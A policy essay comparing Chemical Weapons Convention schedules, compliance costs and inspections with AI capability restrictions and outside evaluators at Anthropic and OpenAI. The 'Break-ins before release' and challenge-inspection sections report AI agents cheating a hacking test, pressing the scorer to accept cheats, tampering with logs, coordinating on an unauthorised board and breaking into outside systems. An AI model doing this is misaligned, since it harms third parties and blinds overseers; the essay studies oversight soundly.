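Known weapons are the easiest case because much of the dangerous knowledge consists of facts. Relatively few documents contain the steps for producing a particular pathogen, and a model does not need them to write software or summarise a contract. A classifier can find many of those documents, and leaving them out of the training data does little harm to the model's other abilities, mostly in neighbouring parts of chemistry and biology.

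New weapons are harder, even within biology. Anthropic's threshold for them is the ability to replace the rare experts a new weapon would require. It judges that its models have crossed its threshold for known weapons but not this one. To test Mythos 5.2, the company had expert teams use it on difficult scientific problems, including one about viruses that infect bacteria. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz 2026) quotes the results. Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days without the model. The equivalent estimate for work done with Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. However, no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model was poor at judging which ideas were new.

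The model was therefore already good at finding and analysing published information but lacked scientific judgement, which developers are trying to improve for every customer. Once a model has that judgement, filtering out a set of documents may do little to stop it from helping with a new weapon, and it might even work out some of the missing facts. As general reasoning improves, dangerous capabilities in biology are likely to become harder to separate from a general model, so a schedule that relied on filtering would need regular retesting.

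**Hacking** is harder to separate because most software flaws are ordinary programming mistakes. Finding one requires working out what the code actually does rather than what its author intended, and fixing it requires the same skill. GRAM made models worse at predicting text about cybersecurity, but they kept what they had learned from general computer code, and the evaluation did not test whether they could still break into systems. A model that had read no security papers but was excellent at programming might well rediscover the common kinds of attack.

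Developers can still restrict some hacking tasks, because finding a flaw and exploiting it do not always improve together. In one of Anthropic's tests, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 found flaws at nearly the same rate (79.4% and 78.7% of trials), but Mythos 5.1 took full control of the program in 17 cases and Opus 5 in four. A classifier can allow work that only finds the flaw and block work that also builds the attack.

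Since July 2026, Anthropic has let any user of Opus 5 search for flaws in source code, the form in which programmers write software, and it extended this to Fable 5.1 in September. It still blocks the same search in compiled programs, the form that computers run. Its stated reason is that attackers more commonly work on compiled programs. Both searches require much the same understanding of software, so the company is judging who is likely to be asking. That judgment resembles the Convention's general purpose criterion more than its schedules. It will sometimes be wrong, because some defenders have only the compiled program and attackers can get the source code of any open-source project.

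**Autonomy** is the ability to pursue a long task without supervision. It is the hardest of the three to separate. In their policies, companies are most concerned about one form of it, automated AI research. METR, an independent evaluator, assessed Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic and found it especially strong on tasks with clear scores and plenty of feedback, but still below expert level at the judgement that open-ended research requires, such as predicting which experiments will work. These skills don't come from any particular set of documents, so a developer has nothing to filter out. A module for them would have to contain much of what makes the model useful.

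Anthropic has tried to restrict one application of autonomy, building advanced AI models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 describes classifiers that looked for attempts to do this, including work on large-scale training systems and the design of AI chips. The company said that the classifiers should not affect the vast majority of AI research. Such a classifier recognises a topic, so a model blocked from designing a training system keeps its planning ability and can use it on a drug trial or accounting software.

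Those other uses are a large part of what customers pay for. Anthropic's web page for Claude Fable 5.2 advertises that the model can run loosely defined engineering work for days and coordinate more than a thousand subordinate AI agents. Without those abilities, customers would lose the main reason to choose Fable over a cheaper model.

Even the people who measure autonomy disagree about whether it has reached a dangerous level. Anthropic's threshold includes a doubling of the pace of AI progress. Shortly before the release of Mythos 5.2, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed the threshold, and Mowshowitz strongly disagrees. A developer that can't agree with outside observers on whether a model has a capability will also struggle to prove that it has removed that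 capability.

How separable a capability is depends mainly on how much other work uses the same knowledge or skill. Little other work requires the recipe for a particular toxin, but much paid work requires understanding code, and almost all paid work requires planning and judgement. So the capabilities that are hardest to separate also tend to be the most valuable. Negotiators could put sarin and phosgene on different lists because they are different substances. An AI developer cannot always sell the useful part of a model and withhold the dangerous part, because the two overlap heavily for hacking and are nearly the same for autonomy. A schedule that listed autonomy would in practice list the most capable general-purpose models.

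## Estimating what a restriction costs the industry

If listing a capability restricts, in practice, the models that have it, governments need to know roughly how much useful work they would be giving up. American politicians had a similar argument about chemicals in the 1990s, and the US government has since published figures on what the treaty costs companies. Most of the forecasts made during that argument were much too high.

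### How many firms the treaty reached

During the ratification debate, the White House fact sheet *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective* put the number of affected companies at about 2,000, while critics put it as high as 8,000. Baker Spring (1996) of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, counted more than 7,700 production facilities in *The Chemical Weapons Convention: Unverifiable, Unenforceable, and A Burden To Business*.

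Estimates for each category of chemical varied even more. The table compares three forecasts with the number of forms companies actually filed. The 1997 forecast comes from *The Chemical Weapons Convention: Potential Effects on U.S. Industry*, in which the law firm Pillsbury Madison & Sutro advised clients. The 1999 forecast comes from the Bureau of Export Administration's *Assessment of the Costs and Benefits of BXA Regulation*. The actual numbers come from the 2025 *Supporting Statement for Chemical Weapons Convention Declaration and Report Handbook and Forms*, published by the same bureau, now called the Bureau of Industry and Security.

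| Category | Office of Technology Assessment, 1993 (plants) | Pillsbury, 1997 (firms or facilities) | Bureau of Export Administration, 1999 (companies) | Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025 (forms filed in a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | A few | About 10 | 36 | 2 |
| Schedule 2 | 200–300 | About 100 | 62 | 64 |
| Schedule 3 | About 1,000 | About 1,000 | 156 | 86 |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | At least 10,000 | About 3,000 | 1,911 | 498 |

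The columns count different things, since one company can own many plants and file several forms. Some of the forms came from trading companies that make no chemicals. Even so, the number of forms filed by makers of unlisted organic chemicals was only about a quarter of the number of companies the government had expected to hear from. The 725 "respondents" in the Federal Register (2025) notice consist of 654 filings, 21 inspections and an estimated 50 requests for information.

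The White House's estimate was therefore closer than its critics', though still too high. Both estimates were too high partly because officials wrote the American rules as narrowly as they thought the treaty allowed. The 1999 assessment gives the example of a site with three plants that make 90, 30 and 10 kg of a Schedule 2 chemical with a 100 kg threshold. The site makes 130 kg in total but has nothing to declare, because no single plant passes the threshold. Officials also exempted food ingredients, refinery products and weak mixtures. They did not know how many companies these exemptions spared, but believed the number was substantial.

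The critics may therefore have been counting firms that a broader reading would have covered. A government can choose such a reading, as Britain does by asking for reports of even small amounts. For AI, the wording of an entry could affect the cost as much as the choice of capability.

### What compliance cost

In 1993 the Office of Technology Assessment expected the paperwork to be a small burden for large companies and a heavier one for small firms. It was less sure what inspections would cost. The company that hosted the first American trial inspection reported spending $10,000 and 100 hours of staff time, but industry representatives doubted that a real inspection would cost so little. The Defense Department estimated $200,000 to $500,000 for large sites with secret or highly proprietary work. The Office thought this might be too high, because sites would need to make some preparations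 only once and staff would get quicker with practice.

Critics put the figure even higher. Spring warned that direct costs to business could reach $200 million a year and indirect costs could run into billions. The National Center for Public Policy Research also cited $200 million, but as the treaty's yearly cost to the United States, including the inspectorate.

Officials made their own forecast in 1999, after two mock inspections. They expected companies to spend about $378,000 a year on paperwork and $2.17 million on hosting 40 inspections, at $54,172 each. The total was just over $2.5 million.

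The 2025 statement puts the labour cost at $893,863 a year, for 15,815 hours of work. Even this is probably too high. It assumes that each inspection takes a company 577 hours, which is essentially the average from the old mock inspections. At the official wage of $56.52 an hour, that comes to about $32,600 per visit. Companies that hosted real inspections reported an average of $11,928. Using their figure gives:

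*3,698 hours of paperwork × $56.52 + 21 inspections × $11,928 ≈ $460,000 a year*

That is less than a fifth of the 1999 forecast, before adjusting for inflation, and about one four-hundredth of Spring's upper estimate. Inspections cost less partly because the mock ones took place at Schedule 1 and Schedule 2 plants, whereas most real ones last about two days and are at plants that make unlisted chemicals. There were also only about half as many inspections as officials had expected. The average is not enough to determine whether the Defense Department was right about the most sensitive sites.

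The paperwork figures are based on little evidence. Officials estimated the time needed for each form from a trial with nine companies, only two of which tested the Schedule 3 form. The total leaves out the costs to companies that study the rules and find they have nothing to declare, as well as the profitable work that staff could have done instead. But even if the true cost were ten times the official figure, it would be under $9 million, compared with the roughly $4.9 billion the industry spent on environmental rules in 1992.

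Small firms carry more of the burden relative to their size. A declaration for unlisted chemicals takes an estimated 5.3 hours, or about $300 of staff time. A company whose activities have not changed can file a one-page form instead, but this saves only 12 minutes because nearly all the work is collecting the figures. When the government asked for public comments on the requirements in March 2025, it received none.

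The industry's lobbyists had warned that staying out of the treaty could cost exporters $600 million a year in sales. The United States joined in time to avoid any such loss, so their estimate was never tested. If only 1% of that loss would have occurred, joining saved $6 million a year in sales, several times what companies now spend on compliance. The companies would have gained less than that, since only part of sales is profit.

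### The cost that the chemical figures leave out

A restriction can cost an industry money in three ways. Companies may lose business that the restriction prohibits. They may turn away lawful customers by mistake. They also have to pay for safeguards, including staff time and equipment. The American figures cover only the cost of safeguards.

This omission hardly matters for Schedule 1. The United States has no declared commercial plant that makes these chemicals above the 100-gram threshold, and companies gave notice of only four imports or exports in the year covered by the 2025 statement. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Trade Impact of Chemical Weapons Convention Under Review* explains that the government still has to certify to Congress every year whether the limits on Schedule 1 chemicals significantly harm chemical, biotechnology and drug companies. An AI law could usefully copy this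 yearly check, since the market for an AI capability can grow much faster than the market for nerve agents.

AI safeguards alone could cost more than the whole American chemical industry spends on the treaty. Anthropic's first published classifiers added 23.7% to the computing needed to run a model, so a company that spent $1 billion a year on that computing would have paid another $237 million. If the later two-stage design cut that to a fortieth, the extra cost would fall to about $6 million, but the comparison is rough because the two results had different baselines.

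Lost business can be much more expensive. While export controls kept Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market, each week removed about 1.9% of a year's use. The later classifiers refused about 0.05% of ordinary requests, and at that rate they would take about 38 years to block as many requests as one week's withdrawal. Stronger safeguards may therefore save a developer money if they make a withdrawal less likely.

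### A worked estimate

The cost of wrong refusals depends on what customers use a model for. Suppose that out of every million requests, 10,000 concern biology or chemistry close to weapons work, 30,000 concern computer security and 300,000 concern other programming. These figures are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, and developers could replace them with counts from their own records.

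| Rule | Calculation | Lawful requests blocked per million |
|---|---|---|
| Screen for weapons help, applying the published rate only to nearby subjects | 1% × 0.05% | 5 |
| Screen for weapons help, applying the published rate to all requests | 0.05% | 500 |
| Close security work to ordinary customers, if vetted ones make half the requests | 3% × 50% | 15,000 |
| Close security work to everyone | 3% | 30,000 |
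| Close security work and half of other programming | 3% + 15% | 180,000 |

The published rate of 0.05% suggests about 500 wrong refusals per million requests across the whole service. Anthropic measured that rate across ordinary traffic, most of which has nothing to do with weapons, so it already reflects the harmless subjects. Multiplying it by the share of nearby requests discounts for those subjects a second time and gives only five per million, which is almost certainly too low.

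Those 500 refusals would affect some users more than others. If they all came from the 10,000 requests about related biology and chemistry, one in 20 of those requests would be refused. Most customers would never notice, but a virologist might be refused several times a week and switch to another company's model. An average over all users doesn't show this, just as the average cost of a chemical inspection doesn't show the burden on a small firm.

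If security work makes up 3% of use, as assumed here, closing it to ordinary customers blocks 30 times as many requests as the narrow screening does. With vetted customers making half of security requests, closing it would still block more than the screening as long as security work made up more than 0.1% of use.

Customers still get some value from many blocked requests, because Anthropic passes them to an older model. If the older model's answer is worth 80% as much to the customer, blocking the 15,000 requests is equivalent to losing 3,000 completely. That is still six times the loss from the narrow screening. This estimate assumes that all requests are worth the same, which probably understates the loss in security work, where finding one serious flaw can be worth a great deal.

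The last row shows the effect of defining a field broadly. Most security flaws are ordinary programming mistakes, so a rule against "finding flaws in software" could block more than a sixth of all requests in this example, even though few of the people making those requests would consider their work security work.

### Which listings would be cheap

**Help with mass-casualty weapons** looks like a Schedule 1 chemical, provided the entry covers help with weapons and not the surrounding science. Developers forgo almost no business by restricting it, and they wrongly refuse few requests, though those refusals are concentrated among biologists and chemists. Anthropic's large cut in its biology blocks suggests that a developer can avoid many wrong refusals by drawing the boundary more carefully. If the entry covered all of virology, developers would still lose little, but the harm to vaccine research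 would be serious.

**Hacking** restrictions could cost the industry a little or a lot, depending on their scope. Blocking requests to build attacks, while letting vetted security teams keep their access, would cost something like the Schedule 3 rules, which are a nuisance for many firms and a real expense for a few. Blocking all hacking-related work would be more like banning phosgene. Software makers would lose a tool for finding flaws in their own products, which would also hurt people who rely on the software but never use AI.

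Restricting general reasoning and coding would remove most of what AI developers sell, so the draft schedule leaves these capabilities unlisted and requires only declarations. Declarations take little staff time. Even if one took a leading AI developer a thousand times as long as the 5.3-hour chemical form, the work would take 5,300 hours, or between two and three people working full time for a year.

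### The dispute over automated AI research

People who expect a restriction on automated AI research to cost the industry little can point out that few customers want this capability at its highest level. Most want a model to write software or analyse documents, and could keep using existing models for that. Anthropic expected its own classifiers for such work not to affect most AI research. If every leading developer had to follow the same rule, none would fall behind its rivals. The main loss would be time, and anyone who fears that AI is improving faster than people can make it safe would count some of that delay as a benefit.

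The opposing argument is that sales are the wrong measure, because developers use automated research mainly to build their next models, so its value shows up in everything they sell later. If METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up inside Anthropic is right, a year's progress would take about 23 months without automated research, or three years at the top of METR's range. Delays that long would also postpone any advances in medicine and science that better models could bring. Counting refused requests would not measure any of these effects.

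Competition makes the second case stronger. Countries that stayed outside the chemical treaty lost trade, but a country that stayed outside an AI agreement could gain, because its developers would keep the faster pace while their rivals slowed down. Unless the agreement penalized outsiders about as heavily as the treaty's trade restrictions did, the companies it bound could lose much more than a year or two.

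The cost depends on whether the rule covers developers' internal work. A rule that only stopped them from selling automated research to outsiders might cost about as much as the controls on a Schedule 2 precursor with a modest market, but it would not restrict the internal work that worries people most. Restricting that work would address the danger, but it would cost developers at least as much as a ban on a bulk product because it would slow the development of all their future products.

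## Declaring and inspecting AI developers

A rule about AI research inside companies would have little effect if nobody outside could check compliance. The table matches each part of the Convention's procedure with its closest AI counterpart.

| In the Convention | Nearest AI counterpart | Is it workable in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Plant site | The developer, together with its data centres | Yes, for the few companies that build the largest models |
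| Tonne | Training compute, or a score on an agreed test | Compute works as a rough guide to whom to check; scores do not work yet |
| Yearly declaration | A report of training runs, internal models, test results and incidents | Partly, since companies publish some of this in their own formats |
| Sample for a laboratory | Tests of a named version of the model on the developer's own computers | Partly, if the developer agrees |
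| Routine inspection | Outside evaluators working inside the company | Early trials at Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Challenge inspection | An outside investigation after an incident | Only if the company invites one |

### Data centre, model or developer

A data centre is the closest physical equivalent of a chemical plant, since it has a fixed location and inspectors can count the chips inside. Baker (2023) points out in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that governments have agreed to disclose more sensitive sites. Nearly all of them declare their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. But inspectors can't tell what a data centre is being used for by looking at its machines, because the same machines can train a new model one day and answer customers' questions the next.

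Inspecting the model itself would get closer to the danger. But a model in development exists in many versions, and a company may use some of them long before it sells any. The risk also depends on how the company handles the model, such as whether it monitors the model everywhere it runs. Apollo Research, which tests models for AI companies, makes both points in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026).

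It is best to inspect the developer, which holds every version of a model, the training records and the people who know what happened. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a trial of this approach at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Over one month, METR assessed the risks from AI agents that the four companies were using internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. This was the closest equivalent so far to routine inspections, although all four companies had volunteered. Data centres would still matter for finding developers who had declared nothing.

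### Break-ins before release

Several models caused real harm in 2026 while companies were still testing them. The largest incident involved OpenAI agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. They were supposed to work separately, but from 7 to 13 July about 1,200 of them shared an unauthorised message board. According to Greenblatt's summary (2026) of an outside investigation, they found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. They also broke into Hugging Face during the incident.

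OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review more than 141,000 of its test runs. It found that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations, because a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that one of these models was a research model that Anthropic never intended for general release. Anthropic later found a fourth break-in, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out in January.

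On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported another case, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access. In this case and the three that Anthropic first disclosed, the testers had switched off the safeguards against hacking to measure the models' full abilities (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

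An AI schedule that applied only to sales would not have covered the research model. Apollo Research argues that testing the finished version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident either, because the problem arose much earlier in development. The Convention's controls on chemicals begin with production, and even earlier for a new Schedule 1 facility. Equivalent duties for AI would begin when a developer starts a large training run, or when it first lets a model act as an agent inside the company.

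These incidents were partly failures of test security, and better isolation might have prevented most of them. Such failures are still a reason to inspect before release, because a regulator who waits for the finished product cannot check how safely the company tested it.

### Measurements, declarations and samples

Test scores are a poor substitute for the tonnes used in the Convention's thresholds, partly because they depend on the model's harness, the software that lets it use tools and carry out tasks. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said in October that a better harness could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Any threshold based on test scores would therefore have to specify the harness too.

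METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before, but the figure depends heavily on the method. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The lowest would mean the pace has barely changed, and the highest that Anthropic now makes nearly three years' progress, at the earlier pace, in one year. Training compute is easier to count, though it does not measure danger.

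For declarations, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific safety claims, which evaluators then try to verify or disprove. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of auditing is premature because companies do not yet make standardised claims that anyone could check cleanly. She adds that there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control.

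Her objection is strong against declarations about risk but weaker against declarations of fact. A developer can report how much compute a training run used, which unreleased models its staff are using, how those models scored on listed tests and what incidents it has found. Chemical declarations are just as limited, and don't require a company to judge how dangerous its plant is.

Yearly declarations would be too slow for AI. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and had replaced it twice by 9 November, so a report filed the following March would mostly describe models that customers no longer used. Developers could instead report at the start of each large training run and again when they first use the model internally.

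Even an honest company will leave things out. Anthropic used an AI agent to search its test records for break-ins, and the search missed a set of records. The company discovered those records, and the fourth break-in, only while gathering material to share with METR. Having to prepare for an outside reader was useful even before METR had seen anything. OPCW inspections have a similar benefit, since many end with advice to add to a declaration.

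Sampling is harder to copy for AI. An OPCW inspector can take a little of a chemical and have a laboratory analyse it. Reproducing an AI test may require the model's weights, as Solaiman noted, but anyone with a copy of the weights has the whole product. Developers are unlikely to send a copy to an outside laboratory, so evaluators will have to work on the developer's computers. Unlike a chemical, a model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. Evaluators can partly address this by studying records of the model's ordinary work, which requires much deeper access than running a test.

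### What older inspection systems teach

Wasil and colleagues compared the OPCW with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, and with agreements on nuclear missiles, arms exports and biological weapons. Their main lesson is that an agreement needs a way to verify compliance. The Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme from 1973 to 1991, with more than 50,000 staff, although it belonged to the Biological Weapons Convention. The convention had no inspectors, and defectors revealed the programme.

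The paper is less convincing when it says that the OPCW's power to make challenge inspections has been crucial to its effectiveness, because nobody has ever used that power. A better precedent for AI may be START I, a treaty that limited American and Soviet nuclear missiles. It let each country keep inspectors around the clock at certain sites in the other, where they checked every vehicle large enough to carry a restricted item. The later New START treaty dropped this practice, and the paper suggests this was because it was expensive and the two countries had come to trust each other more.

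In his review of nuclear inspections, Baker found no known major failures in the best system of each type he studied. However, an earlier IAEA system that concentrated on declared sites repeatedly missed secret ones. The OPCW's routine inspections have the same weakness, as Syria's hidden weapons showed.

Baker recommends that governments start with a limited verification system for AI, with powers they can expand quickly, since the strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones. He also wants ways to check AI chips without revealing what their owners use them for. His proposals concern training on large numbers of specialised chips, so they would do less to control a model that someone can run on a few computers.

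Many of the secret programmes in these studies came to light because people disclosed them. An opposition group exposed Iran's nuclear programme in 2002, defectors exposed a secret Soviet programme, and former weapons experts helped inspectors in Syria. An AI inspection system that counted chips but gave employees no safe way to report violations would lack one of the best sources of evidence.

The IAEA and the OPCW depend largely on governments and the UN Security Council to punish the violations they find, and Russia used its Security Council veto to protect Syria. *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) concludes that nobody should expect countries to comply indefinitely, but that an AI agreement could still be worthwhile if it lasted long enough for scientists to learn how to build advanced AI safely.

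### The evaluators now inside Anthropic and OpenAI

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team of six METR evaluators employee-like access. They have desks and company computers, and can see roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment staff can see. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be accountable for its decisions but cannot publish everything behind them, so it lets outsiders see the evidence and report their conclusions. It compares the evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks.

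OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering four organisations, which it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms differ quite a lot:

| Evaluator | Task | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Assess risks from Anthropic's models | Anthropic has no veto, but can redact set categories of information and decides what belongs in them |
| METR at OpenAI | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest round of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |
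| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Check whether models secretly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | Two reports; OpenAI can ask to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Review OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | One report; OpenAI can ask for redactions, and results on internal-only models stay unpublished |
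| Goodfire at OpenAI | Study the inner workings of models during training | Mainly advises OpenAI's researchers, and will publish some findings |

In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's project with OpenAI lasts six weeks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but says they fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce acknowledges in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

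Both companies have nevertheless given up some control. A year earlier, OpenAI's contracts required testers to get written approval before publishing anything, according to *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025). Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review of the company's August 2026 risk report, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

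Anthropic removed nothing from that review. METR later wrote its first assessment after working inside the company, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic probably redacted more because METR saw more. For the earlier review, METR read only a report that Anthropic had written, while for the later one it interviewed staff and studied internal data. Evaluators with deeper access will learn more that a company wants to keep from its competitors.

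METR could at least tell readers that the evidence was missing and list the kinds it could not discuss, but nobody else can check its reasoning. In November the chair of a House of Commons committee asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), who heads the company's British and Irish business, replied on 4 December that Anthropic would not give the committee the unredacted report. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

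Two of OpenAI's conditions could hide even more. Transluce will have access to at least one internal-only model but cannot publish its results on it, even though one of the models in Anthropic's break-ins was also internal-only. Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside the management will read them, but the public and the government might not. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can say when OpenAI refuses, but the rule still gives the company some control over employees' accounts, the kind of evidence that exposed several secret weapons programmes.

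### Better access than the OPCW, but weaker rights

The evaluators can look far more closely than most OPCW inspectors. METR had the equivalent of two and a half people at Anthropic for eleven weeks, or about 138 person-days. The OPCW spent an average of 21 inspector-days on each Schedule 1 visit in 2024 and eight on each plant that made unlisted chemicals. METR's staff also interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on computing and staffing, while inspectors at a Schedule 3 plant need permission even to see the records.

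AI evaluators such as METR have a much weaker legal position than OPCW inspectors. The inspectors can enter a British factory because a treaty binds the government and a law binds the company, but METR enters Anthropic by invitation. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that Anthropic could take away any power METR has, whereas bank examiners work for the government. He also doubts that an organisation with about 35 employees could monitor a company with thousands.

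Gyges also questions METR's independence. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. It takes no payment from the companies but accepts free use of their models, which he points out is worth a lot of money. These concerns are reasonable, but he goes too far in calling the arrangement an attempt to sabotage oversight. Two months after his article, METR published a blunt statement about the redactions, which suggests that it is willing to embarrass its host.

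The OPCW is not fully independent either. Countries can reject individual inspectors, much as OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff, and unpaid American contributions have put its inspections at risk. But a country that refuses a lawful inspection breaks a treaty with 192 other members. If a company ended METR's access, it would break a public promise, but nothing in the arrangement would stop it from carrying on as before.

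### A challenge inspection for AI

The outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in is the closest the AI industry has come to a challenge inspection. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, worked at OpenAI over six days to find out what the agents had done and why. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) state in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what the report notes.

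Their visit was more like Ukraine inviting the OPCW onto its own territory than one country demanding entry to another. Hugging Face was the victim, but it had no right to send inspectors. METR has since called for independent investigations to find the causes of such behaviour, including the training that encouraged it, and to check whether the developer's remedy works. A full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder, while the Convention allows 84 hours.

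A law could improve on the chemical version by automatically requiring an outside investigation of every break-in above a certain level of damage. Nobody would then have to make the kind of accusation that has deterred governments from requesting challenge inspections. The developer would also have to preserve its logs from the moment it learned of the incident, which would protect evidence as monitoring the exits does at a chemical site. OpenAI's agents have already shown why the logs should be stored where a model cannot alter them.

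### Copied weights and open-weight models

Inspectors can check a chemical stock with simple arithmetic. If a plant made ten tonnes and sold four, six should be left. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so an inspector who finds the original can't tell whether a copy exists elsewhere. Inspectors could check how well a company protects its weights, and they might notice a stolen copy running on thousands of chips, but they would have little chance of finding one that a small group used quietly.

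Open-weight models cause a bigger problem because their developers give copies to everyone. The best of them are not far behind closed models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that on 3 December the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was about six months behind. In October the research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, 2026).

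Adding the Novichoks to the Convention's Schedule 1 took 600 days. That is more than six times as long as a three-month gap between a capability's first appearance in a public product and the point when people can download it, and about three times as long as the gap in cybersecurity. A government that began listing a capability when it first appeared in a public product would probably finish long after people could download it.

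The gap between the leading companies' models and open-weight models may be wider for some dangerous capabilities, since general benchmarks do not measure help with weapons and developers can filter some of that knowledge out of the training data. Inspectors inside the leading companies would also see new capabilities before the public did. Governments could use their reports to forecast what open-weight models will be able to do some months later, and would have time to protect hospitals or software even if they could not stop the release.

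Inspecting an open-weight model is useful only before its release. American and European inspectors have no right to inspect models at the Chinese company that develops Kimi. Wasil and colleagues suggest that the United States and China could avoid the deadlocks of larger bodies by making a two-country agreement like the START treaties. But such agreements depend heavily on good relations. Russia stopped New START inspections in August 2022, during its war in Ukraine, and suspended its participation in the treaty six months later.

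### What AI companies want from the law

AI companies now support some outside checks, as chemical companies did in the 1980s. Anthropic and other developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called on companies to slow development. In early December he proposed that safety laws limit how fast AI systems can improve themselves, according to White's letter.

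Anthropic's detailed proposals have been more cautious. On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill the company had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would also override some state laws. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

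The company has an understandable reason to want a court involved, because a judge might have asked whether a narrower response would be enough before the government took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market in June. Chemical companies also wanted legal protection from officials, and they got warrant requirements and limits on inspections.

The Convention puts the burden of proof on whoever holds a toxic chemical, whereas Anthropic's bill would make the government prove that disaster was close. Proving that could be nearly impossible when nobody fully understands a model's abilities, especially if the developer held the best evidence. The lack of licensing would make this worse if developers could also choose their evaluators, because they could pick lenient ones.

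The chemical industry was also cautious at first, and came to support wider inspections largely because they would extend the burden to foreign competitors. American AI companies have a similar interest in seeing Chinese developers inspected. But unlike the chemical companies, which were not selling nerve agents, AI companies sell the models that inspectors would be checking.

Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. METR's position would be much closer to that of an OPCW inspector if it had a legal right of entry that Anthropic could not withdraw.
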